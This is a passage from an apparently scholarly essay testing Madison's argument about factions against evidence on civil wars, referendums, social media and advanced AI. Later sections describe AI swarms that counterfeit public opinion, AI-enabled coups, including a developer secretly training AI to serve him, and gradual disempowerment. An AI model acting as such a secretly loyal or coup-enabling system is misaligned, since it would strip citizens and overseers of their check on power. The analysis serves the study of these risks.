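Real countries can differ just as sharply on fractionalization and polarization. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol count 55 per cent of Guatemalans as Ladino and 42 per cent as Maya, which gives a fractionalization of 0.52 and a polarization of 0.96. India has a fractionalization of 0.90 and a polarization of 0.35.

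A low polarization score does not mean that a minority is safe from the majority. A country with 90% of its people in one group and 10% in another scores 0.36, the same as a country with ten equal groups. Both may be unlikely to have a civil war, but in the first the majority can pass any law it likes against the minority.

### Which countries have civil wars

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol compared 138 countries in five-year periods from 1960 to 1999. They counted a civil war if fighting between a government and rebels killed at least 25 people a year and at least 1,000 in all. They controlled for income, population, democracy, terrain and exports of raw materials. Polarization was clearly linked to civil war, while fractionalization had almost no link once they accounted for polarization. By their estimate, raising a country's polarization from the average of 0.51 to Guinea's 0.84 would almost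 double the probability of civil war.

For equal groups, their estimates imply that the odds of civil war are roughly four times as high with two groups as with ten, but only about 30 per cent higher with two than with three. That fits Smith's view better than the coalition models, in which three nearly equal rivals can last and two cannot. But these figures are extrapolations, because hardly any country consists of equal groups.

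The results were weaker for religion, the case from which Voltaire and Smith argued. Neither index of religious division was reliably linked to war on its own. When Montalvo and Reynal-Querol used both at once, religious polarization was associated with more war. Among equally polarized countries, those with greater religious fractionalization seemed to have less war, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. South Korea and Sri Lanka, for example, were equally polarized by religion, but South Korea was much more fractionalized and had no civil war in the period. Smith would have predicted this pattern, but both results became unreliable once the analysis also included ethnic divisions.

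The ethnic results also have exceptions. Belgium, at 0.87, is among the more polarized countries but has had no civil war in modern times. Liberia has a fractionalization of 0.89 and a polarization of only 0.39, yet civil war broke out there in 1989. When Montalvo and Reynal-Querol excluded sub-Saharan Africa and included both ethnic indices, the estimate for polarization was no longer statistically significant.

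The Oxford economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler used a measure closer to Madison's worry about a faction near a majority. They called a country ethnically dominated if one ethnic group made up between 45 and 90 per cent of its population. A group that large can often get its way by voting, and the remaining minority is still big enough to be worth exploiting. An early version of their study found some evidence that such countries had more civil wars. Collier also reported in 2001 that very diverse countries had fewer civil wars than homogeneous ones.

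This supports Madison less than it first appears to. Collier said he chose the range of 45 to 90 per cent because it gave the largest and most statistically significant effect. A researcher who tries enough ranges is likely to find one that looks important by chance. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol tested the same range on their own data and found no significant effect. In their published article, *Greed and grievance in civil war* (2004), Collier and Hoeffler concluded that political and social grievances, including ethnic and religious divisions, explained little, while economic conditions that make a rebellion viable explained considerably more. Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner extended the data to 2004 in *Beyond greed and grievance* (2009) and again found little evidence that motives explain where civil wars happen.

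The political scientists Fearon and Laitin (2003) similarly found that their measures of cultural diversity did not help to identify the countries where civil wars broke out, but that conditions favouring insurgents did fairly well. They did not deny that ethnic hatred motivates many rebels, but argued that it is too common to explain something as rare as a civil war, and that a few rebels can keep an insurgency going in the right conditions.

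That last point is a more serious problem for Madison than the missing link to diversity. His first condition, that power follows votes, does not hold for a few hundred rebels in the mountains. They do not need a majority even of their own group, so they can fight whether the country has two groups or fifty.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Fearon and Laitin studied when wars began, while Montalvo and Reynal-Querol studied whether a war was under way. If polarization makes wars last longer without making them start more often, both results could be right. The choice of index also matters. When Montalvo and Reynal-Querol switched to Fearon and Laitin's definition of civil war, its link to polarization was still significant, but only barely.

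The effect of the number of groups may also depend on what they are fighting over. Joan Esteban, Laura Mayoral and Debraj Ray (2012) found that polarization is associated with conflict where the winners gain something their whole group can enjoy, such as political power or an official religion. Fractionalization matters more where the winners must divide the prize, as with oil money, because each member of a small group gets a larger share. Having many small groups rather than two large ones may therefore make conflict less likely over religion but not over oil.

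All these studies compare countries that differ in many ways besides the number of their groups. Empires drew some of these countries' borders, and past wars and expulsions changed who lives where, so the mix of groups may be a result of conflict as well as a cause. Researchers also have to decide which differences divide a population into groups. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol counted only the ethnic divisions they considered most important. But a difference that people fight over in one country may hardly matter in another.

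### The same two peoples in Zambia and Malawi

Daniel Posner, an American political scientist, found a case that avoids some of these difficulties. The border between Zambia and Malawi runs through the homelands of the Chewas and the Tumbukas. British administrators drew it in the 1890s with little regard for who lived there, so there is no obvious reason for the two peoples to differ more on one side than the other. *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004) documents that the cultural differences between them are the same in both countries.

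Chewas and Tumbukas were political opponents in Malawi and allies in Zambia. Posner interviewed a few dozen people in each of four villages near the border, one Chewa and one Tumbuka on each side. In the Malawian villages, about three in five said they would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group, compared with about one in five in the Zambian villages. More than half of the Malawians said they would not marry someone from the other group, compared with about a quarter of the Zambians.

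Posner attributed the contrast to the size of each group relative to its country. In Malawi the Chewas are the largest group, and the Tumbukas are roughly a tenth of the population. Estimates of the Chewa share range from about a third by descent to more than half by language. A Malawian politician can build a national following on either group. In Zambia each group is less than a tenth of the population, so a politician who appealed only to Chewas or only to Tumbukas would lose. Zambian politicians treat both as part of a larger bloc of easterners, which competes with blocs from other regions.

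Posner's comparison of Malawi and Zambia is the best evidence in this literature for Madison's claim about variety. The same two peoples live in both countries, but they were less hostile in Zambia, where each was too small a share of the population to hope for power alone. A larger population cannot explain the difference, because both countries had about ten million people at the time. In Posner's account, variety can weaken the hostility itself, because politicians have no reason to encourage it.

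The comparison also shows why counting cultural groups can mislead. Zambia has about seventy tribes, but in national politics they have often divided into four main language blocs. Seventy equal groups would have a polarization of 0.06, and four would have 0.75. The Chewas and Tumbukas got along in Zambia partly because they had joined the same side. Politicians who need a national majority have a reason to combine small groups into large ones, as Calhoun predicted, and this may again reduce the variety that Madison relied on.

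Posner's study covers only four villages in two countries, so any other difference between the countries could explain the result. Malawi's first president, Hastings Banda, made Chewa the national language and removed Tumbuka from schools and radio. The villagers may have been reacting to three decades of his rule rather than to the size of the groups. Posner's theory can explain some of this, since favouring the Chewas was a sensible way to hold power only where there were enough of them. But another ruler might have treated the same groups differently, and two countries are too few to separate the effect of the ruler's choices from the effect of group size.

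### Referendums on minority rights

About half of the American states let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot if they collect enough signatures. *Federalist* No. 10 gives two reasons to expect such votes to endanger minorities. Voters decide without representatives to refine their views, and a single state contains fewer interests than the Union.

Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, studied more than three decades of state and local votes on housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policies. Voters approved more than three-quarters of the citizen initiatives that restricted civil rights, compared with about a third of all initiatives and popular referendums. She concluded that direct democracy promotes majority tyranny. The successful measures included a California initiative to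 repeal fair access to housing and a Colorado initiative to limit gay rights, both of which *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* (2013) also describes.

Restrictive measures usually won once they reached the ballot, but the approval rates do not show how many such measures there would have been without direct democracy. Campaigners spend money on signatures where they expect to win, so the high success rate may partly reflect their choice of measures that were likely to pass. Gamble also did not compare these votes with the record of elected legislatures, which passed the segregation laws of the South.

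Lewis (2008), in *Majority Rule*, compared states with and without direct democracy on seven policies, including bans on same-sex marriage and affirmative action as well as laws that protected minorities. He counted acts of the legislature along with popular votes. Minorities tended to face a greater risk in the states with direct democracy, but the effect seemed to depend on whether the public supported them. As Condorcet's theorem would suggest, following the majority more closely helps a minority only if most people wish it well.

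Lewis's comparison is better than Gamble's, but states did not adopt direct democracy at random. It is most common in the West, where populations and party systems differ from those in the rest of the country. Bochsler and Hug point out in *How minorities fare under referendums* that studies within one country are also limited because the national government often constrains what each part of the country can do. Federal courts would strike down some of the harshest measures an American state could pass, so the results may understate what an unconstrained majority would do.

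Averages can hide a minority's defeats on the measures that concern it most directly. In *Are There Winners and Losers*, Hajnal and Louch examined how often voters of each race ended up on the winning side in some thirty years of California ballot measures. Across all subjects, minority voters did about as well as white voters. But on measures about race and ethnicity, such as those on illegal immigration, affirmative action and bilingual education, Latinos and Asian Americans were considerably less likely to win than whites. A minority that usually agrees with the majority about bonds and parks can still lose when the vote is about the minority itself. Requiring more than a simple majority would help minorities block such measures, but it would also make it harder for them to pass their own.

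Donovan (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities*, gives a reason why these votes go badly for unpopular groups. A voter choosing between candidates thinks about parties, past performance and many issues, so one group's rights rarely decide the election. A ballot measure puts a single question to voters, and if that question is about a minority's rights, the vote can become a judgment on whether people like the minority. The minority also has no votes to trade, as Buchanan and Tullock had pointed out. Donovan adds that the campaigns may themselves change opinion, and argues that those against same-sex marriage in 2004 could make people less sympathetic to gay men and lesbians in general.

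The same campaigns also show that a shared attitude can easily unite a majority whose interests differ. In November 2004 voters in eleven states decided on bans on same-sex marriage, and all eleven passed. Two years later, Lewis counted twelve ballot measures on minority rights in ten states, and the minority lost eleven of them. Those states differed in climate, industry and religion, but enough of their voters wanted the same thing. Public opinion then changed across the country, and in 2012 voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage.

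In a historical review of the past sixty years, Murray and Shaw (2026) found that opponents of the civil-rights movement's gains repeatedly turned to ballot measures, and sometimes won. They note that others have used ballot measures for progressive ends. Their review shows that the pattern Gamble described extends beyond the period she studied, but they do not estimate whether legislatures would have treated minorities better.

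### Large and small electorates

Comparing direct democracy with legislatures tests Madison's hope that representatives would refine the public's views, but testing his claim about size requires comparing large electorates with small ones. The political scientists Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler did this in a 1998 reply to Gamble, who had combined city and county votes with statewide votes. They found that larger jurisdictions were less likely than smaller ones to pass measures against minorities.

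Madison would have expected this result, but the number of interests may not have caused it. Places with many people also tend to have more college graduates, newspapers and members of the minority in question, any of which could make voters more tolerant. Ideally, a researcher would compare places with equally tolerant residents and different numbers of interests, but such pairs are hard to find.

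Size does not reliably protect minorities. California is the most populous state and one of the most varied, yet its voters repealed a fair-housing law in 1964, voted to deny public services to illegal immigrants in 1994 and banned same-sex marriage in 2008.

A bad law in a large jurisdiction also reaches more people. Suppose a state has fifty equal counties, each county would pass a law against some minority with probability 0.6, and the state as a whole would pass it with probability 0.3. If the counties decide, the expected share of the minority living under the law is about 60 per cent, but anyone who can afford to move has other counties to choose from. If the state decides, the expected share falls to 30 per cent, but the law covers either everyone or no one. A person who cares most about being able to escape the law might reasonably prefer that the counties decide.

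By 1992, the Colorado cities of Denver, Boulder and Aspen had passed laws that protected gay people from discrimination. That year, opponents put an amendment to the state constitution on the ballot to cancel those laws and forbid new ones, and it won with 53 per cent of the vote. The larger electorate thus voted to take away protections that smaller ones had granted. The amendment never took effect, because courts blocked it and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1996, so a judicial veto protected the minority rather than the variety of Colorado's voters.

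## Technology that makes combining cheap and numbers less necessary, 2001–2026

Madison thought that people with an oppressive aim would struggle to find one another in a large country and could not carry it out without a majority. Technology could remove both difficulties. The internet has already largely removed the first by letting scattered people meet easily. The effect of advanced AI is still mostly a forecast, but it might let a few people do what has always taken many soldiers, officials and workers, and power would then no longer depend on votes.

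### Whether the internet abolished distance

In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the internet lets people choose what they see so precisely that they mostly hear from those who agree with them, and that like-minded groups push their members to extremes. He and two colleagues tested the second claim in 2005, though not online. They gathered about sixty Coloradans, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, into small like-minded groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions. Afterward, the groups generally held more extreme views, and their members disagreed less with one another.

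The political theorist Danielle Allen put more emphasis on how easily people with extreme views can now find one another. According to a 2008 blog post, No Left Turns' *Danielle Allen 2.0*, she already believed that the internet had made majority faction easier to form than ever. In *How Social Media Undermined Constitutional Architecture*, she argues that rivers and mountains once kept such people apart, so they had to go through representatives to be heard, and that Facebook removed this safeguard.

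The legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen worried more about speed. Axios' *The Founding Fathers vs. social media* (2018) reported his view that representation was meant to slow deliberation so that reason could prevail. He made the case at length that autumn in *The Atlantic*'s *America Is Living James Madison's Nightmare*. In *The Ultimate Justice of the People*, the political scientist Greg Weiner compares Supreme Court confirmations in 1789 and 2018. In 1789 the Senate confirmed George Washington's first six nominees within two days, almost certainly before the public noticed. In 2018 people took sides on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination at once, but the confirmation took three months. Slow institutions can therefore replace some of the delay that slow communication used to cause.

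Facebook is one of several technologies that have made distance matter less. Madison noticed in 1833 that steamboats and railroads were bringing the Union together, and the telegraph, radio and television came later. Goldford (2021), in *The Shrinking Extended Republic*, blames television and talk radio as well as social media.

Easy online contact also helps small, scattered groups more than large ones. People whose opinion is shared by one person in a million could hardly meet before the internet, whereas people who agreed with half the country already had parties, churches and newspapers. In November 2021, hundreds of people gathered in Dallas expecting to see John F. Kennedy Jr., who had died in 1999. The Catholic magazine America (2021) took this as evidence that the internet had turned the country into eighteenth-century Rhode Island. Unlike Rhode Island's debtors, however, the Dallas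 crowd could not win elections.

### Two national blocs

Madison's other protection, the variety of interests, has weakened too. In 1984 about 190 of the 435 congressional districts voted for one party for president and the other for the House, but in 2020 only 16 did. The parties used to overlap, with conservative Democrats in the South and liberal Republicans in the Northeast. In *Uncivil Agreement* (2018), Liliana Mason documents how Americans' race, religion and ideology have come to line up with their party. Truman expected overlapping memberships to restrain the strongest group, but there are now fewer of them. The country still has thousands of organised interests, but in national elections most of them belong to one of two blocs, each close to a majority.

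Much of this sorting happened before social media. It began after the civil-rights laws of the 1960s, as white southerners gradually moved to the Republicans. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2017) found that polarization grew most among older Americans, who used the internet least. They later compared twelve rich countries over about four decades. Hostility between parties rose fastest in the United States and fell in six of the others, although all twelve had the internet.

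### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

During the 2020 election, Meta worked with outside academics to change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw, and the first results were published in 2023. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithm-ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part for three months. Users with the new feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their opinions and their feelings about the other party hardly changed. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the amount that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, again with no measurable effect on polarization. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, which did not make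 them noticeably less hostile to the other party.

The experiments count against the idea that feeds alone make people hate their opponents. But three months is short compared with decades of sorting, and the participants' friends mostly kept their ordinary feeds. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed may have been milder than usual.

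Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found some effects on users' political attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,250 users a browser tool that moved hostile political posts up or down their feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Users who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched users from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed for seven weeks. The users' opinions on several issues became more conservative, but their feelings about the two parties did not change significantly.

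None of these experiments tested the protection that Madison expected from distance. They measured what people want, but distance limited people's ability to act on those wants. Changing one person's feed also can't show what happens when everybody can find everybody else.

Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied the Russian social network VK. Its first users were students at the founder's university in St Petersburg, and it spread early to the cities they came from. The number of users in each city was therefore partly accidental, which let the researchers compare cities with more and fewer users. After a disputed parliamentary election in December 2011, protests were more likely and larger where VK had more users. They estimated that 10 per cent more users meant 19 per cent more protesters. But VK did not turn people against the government. If anything, support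 for the government was higher where VK had more users. The network seems to have made it easier for people who were already unhappy to act together.

The protesters were citizens resisting their rulers, so easier communication helped them act together in their own defense, which Madison feared the people of a very large republic could not do. It did not help them for long. Vladimir Putin won the presidency three months later, and by the end of 2014 owners friendly to the Kremlin controlled VK.

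### Counterfeit majorities

The internet made it easier for people to learn how many others agree with them, but AI may make it harder again. Madison warned in 1791 that public opinion is easier to counterfeit in a large country. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how someone might counterfeit it with a *swarm* of AI-controlled accounts. These accounts keep lasting identities, pursue a common aim, adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms with little supervision. Investigators could often catch older automated accounts because they posted the same things at the same times. The accounts in a swarm would vary their wording, posting times and communities, while one person directed thousands of them.

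Suppose that 1,000 people discuss a measure online, 300 in favour and 700 against. Someone adds 500 false accounts in favour, so the measure seems to have 800 supporters out of 1,500. If 400 of the real opponents then switch sides to follow the apparent majority, the measure has the support of 700 of the 1,000 real people. Schroeder and colleagues add that crowds judge well only when their members judge independently. Condorcet's theorem and Madison's argument also require this independence.

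The evidence that such campaigns work is weak so far. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues predict that AI could overcome the limits of an operation run by people. They report that deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings, had appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people read, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Schroeder and colleagues do not document a complete swarm, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on Africa from October 2026, still calls infiltration by swarms "a plausible scenario".

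Defences against swarms might also hinder real movements. Platforms can look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence, but people who have just heard of an outrage also post similar things at the same time. Requiring proof of identity would stop many false accounts but also endanger dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

### How well AI persuades

AI can also change people's minds by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, without being told which. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the position again.

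The table gives the average shift towards the position, in points, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuader | Shift achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

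The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the positions, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. Among people initially opposed to a position, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of people.

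AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

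In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence, and AI increased them by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect wore off within five to ten months. When the researchers questioned people from the first three experiments again, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about policy. A campaign might make up for the decay by talking to people repeatedly, but nobody has tested that.

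Persuasion still works through votes, so it leaves Madison's first condition in place and mainly threatens the third, that groups have independent motives. If one system argues for the same measure to tobacco planters, fishermen and merchants, and gives each group the reasons it likes best, it can move them all at once, as the slump did in the model of *Federalist* No. 10. Rival campaigns might cancel each other out, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions those systems argue for.

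### Whether AI helps citizens to organise

The same tools could help people who want to resist. According to No Left Turns, Allen thought the internet might revive reasoned public argument as well as faction. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could let small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents. Openly labelled assistants could also help people take part in politics when they lack the time or do not speak the language well enough. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system that drafts a common statement for people who disagree. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

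Olson's reasoning suggests that middle-sized groups would benefit first. In the earlier example of a limit on imports, none of the hundred mills with $80,000 each at stake would pay for a $500,000 campaign alone. If AI cut the cost to $50,000, any one of them would. None of the million households on the other side would pay until the cost fell below the $12 that each stood to lose. An AI assistant that read every bill and wrote to legislators on its owner's behalf might bring the cost that low. But legislators take letters seriously partly because writing them takes some effort, and they might give little weight to a million letters that took none.

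Governments can use AI against organisers too. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors allowed much criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act. The censorship required very many human readers, and AI could do much of that reading.

People in any country with an open internet can now easily find and talk to others who think like them, so that part of the fourth condition no longer holds. They must still agree on a plan and trust one another, and crowds that meet online often fail at both. Madison's remark about distrust may apply more strongly when nobody can be sure that an ally is a real person.

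### What rulers have needed people for

Madison's first condition, that power follows votes, depends partly on whether people will obey a leader who ignores the result. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs people to guard the building, arrest the winner and collect taxes. In August 1991, hardline Soviet leaders tried to take power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament. An elite KGB unit would not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the government imprisoned him and found other commanders who obeyed.

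Workers have had similar power without votes. In 1893, Belgian workers went on a general strike until parliament gave every adult man a vote, although it gave richer and better-educated men extra votes. But being needed protects workers only if they are free to refuse work. South Carolina's planters depended completely on the labour of slaves, but the slaves gained very little political power from it.

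Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that sufficiently capable AI would let a small group seize power with little human help, and they describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone who builds AI might secretly train it to serve him, and that loyalty could pass to later systems if the AI helps build them. The leaders of a company or government might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, attack computer networks or design weapons.

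AI could make tyranny easier even if it replaced only some of the people a ruler needs to enforce his orders. Suppose he needs 100,000 people to enforce the cancellation of an election, but only a tenth of the country's 400,000 soldiers, police and officials would obey. With 40,000 people, he fails. If AI can do 70 per cent of the work, he needs only 30,000 and succeeds, although nobody has become more willing to help him. He can also afford to pay each person much more when he needs 30,000 than when he needs 100,000.

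A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a ruler who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. Instead of depending on his generals, he would depend on machines whose aims he might have misjudged. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but not one who trusted his engineers.

### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose their power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that they depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people for long without failing. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen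 a society without that dependence.

They argue that competition gives each firm a reason to hand control to AI, even if all of them would prefer not to, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose to one that lets better and faster AI decide. Wages currently make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI does the work, wages fall, and people have less money to influence what the economy produces. The companies that profit can then spend more on influencing laws and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented.

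In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, people live comfortably on shares or government payments but have a shrinking say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. A government that can live on oil revenue needs educated, productive taxpayers less, so it has less reason to invest in them or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect on governments and companies. They think employers would first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior staff.

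The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. AI might be worse than oil, because an oil state still needs soldiers, officials and workers, whether citizens or foreigners. But Norway's experience suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives make a large difference.

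### One model in many hands' place

Anthropic has tried to build a version of human refusal into its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company wants Claude to have, says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such a plan requires and to refuse, even if Anthropic asks. The company admits that it has no full solution to the wider danger that whoever controls the best AI systems could hold extreme power.

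Copies of one AI model are a poor substitute for many people in one respect, because they don't decide independently. If fifty-one soldiers decide separately, and each obeys with probability 0.3, a majority will obey only about once in 700 attempts, as with the groups in the earlier model. Fifty-one copies of the same AI would probably all obey or all refuse, so the risk would stay at 0.3. A model that practically never obeyed such an order would be safer than any army, but everyone's safety would then depend on the people who train it, who could retrain it to obey.

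A developer may also apply different rules to different versions of its model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published online by the California Law Review, praises how Claude's constitution treats conscientious refusal, but argues that the document does not govern the version deployed to the American military, where refusal might matter most.

### Bottlenecks, wide access and human control

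Economists have a reason to expect people to remain necessary for a long time. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) showed that if some essential tasks are hard to automate, they limit what the economy can produce, however good machines become at the rest. The people who do those tasks become more valuable. In the war in Ukraine, for example, drones now do much of the killing, but both armies still need hundreds of thousands of people.

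If a ruler still needs 2,000 electricians and chip engineers, those workers have something like a veto, because they can stop him by all refusing to work. But he can select, watch and reward 2,000 people much more easily than two million, and those 2,000 have little reason to use their power for anyone else. Bottlenecks like this therefore protect the public best while they involve many ordinary workers.

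The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations will adopt AI over decades, and that much human work will be directing and supervising it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume technical progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That seems a fair criticism, since voters who lose their jobs could elect governments that tax or restrict AI. They would have to do so while officials still need to obey election results, because after that they would have no means of enforcing a promise to share the profits.

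The other common answer is wide access, and Drago and Laine want to spread both AI's benefits and control of it widely. If opposition parties, courts and local governments have systems as capable as the president's, they can detect a plot and resist it. But access to the same model does not mean equal power, because someone with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies. Access to swarms may not equalize power either, since Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest groups could match dishonest ones without using the same deception.

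In October 2026, armies, police forces and tax offices still depended on people, and no government had shown that it could do without them. AI had therefore not yet broken the condition that power follows votes, though wealth and organisation had already weakened it. If AI replaces most of these people, it will also threaten the condition that the government is not itself a faction, because officials who could fund and enforce their decisions without the public's help would no longer need to win elections.

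## Whether a few AI-empowered factions would check one another

Madison's argument that people are safer in a republic with many factions does not apply where only a few factions matter. People are not necessarily in danger there, because a few rivals might restrain one another in some other way. Madison relied on such restraint when he defended a government of three branches, each able to resist the others.

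An *AI-empowered faction* is a company, government or group whose power rests mainly on control of advanced AI rather than on the number of its supporters. It may not need a majority, or even an ally, to do serious harm. On its own, a company can release a dangerous model, and a government with an automated army might cancel an election. The table shows the risk that an oppressive measure goes ahead. It extends the earlier model of *Federalist* No. 10, in which each faction independently wants the measure with probability 0.3.

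| Number of factions | If a majority must want it | If any one can do it alone | If all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.657 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.832 | 0.002 |
| 11 | 0.078 | 0.980 | under 0.00001 |

With a single faction, the risk would be 0.3 in every column. Adding factions lowers the risk if the measure needs a majority of them or all of them, but raises it if any one faction can carry out the measure alone. A few factions can therefore check one another only if the others are able and willing to stop one that acts alone.

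### How many factions there are

Six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026: SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the others. China also has several strong developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. None of these companies fully fits the definition yet, because each still depends on customers, employees and a government that lets it operate.

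No developer has held a secure lead since March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 in a popular public ranking. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. This suggests there could soon be many more than six factions, but using a model on a large scale takes many chips. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent, though their data left out most of the world's AI chips. They also found that companies' share of computing power had doubled from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent.

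Counting the companies overstates how many independent factions there are, because some own stakes in others. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025. Microsoft, which owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic as well, and so did Nvidia.

The number of factions also depends on who is competing. Among states, two lead in AI. Within the United States there may be six factions, but if the government can command all of them, they are effectively part of a single faction. If the government cannot do without one or two of them, the strongest faction may be an alliance between officials and those suppliers.

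### Why a few might be enough

The argument in *Federalist* No. 51 requires only a few bodies, as long as each can block the others and has a selfish reason to do so. Some companies and governments already have this kind of power over AI. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of those chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its best machines to China. But blocking sales works slowly, because developers can keep using the chips they already own.

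States might also restrain one another by threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if a rival tried to build an AI that could dominate everyone else, any great power would spy on the project and, if necessary, sabotage it. According to the paper, each power knows this and so has a reason not to try. The paper compares the result to nuclear deterrence.

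A state's threat to sabotage a rival's project depends on how likely the state thinks the project is to succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the state would lose 100 if the project succeeded, and that sabotage always works but carries a one-in-ten risk of a war in which the state would lose 300. The expected loss from sabotage is then 30, so the state should attempt it only if it thinks the project has more than a 30 per cent chance of success. The threat is weak if the state cannot estimate that chance or if the rival expects the state to underestimate it. The threat also protects only states. Neither China nor the United States has reason to risk a war over what the other's leaders do to their own people with AI.

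The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues more broadly that we should expect several AI powers and that having several would bring advantages. If one AI controlled everything, its developers would have had to get its aims right on the first attempt. With many AI systems of similar strength, people could learn from one failure before building the next system, and the well-behaved systems could contain a bad one, much as societies contain criminals. This holds only if attack is not much easier than defence. Millidge also accepts that competition might gradually favour systems that spend less effort on helping people.

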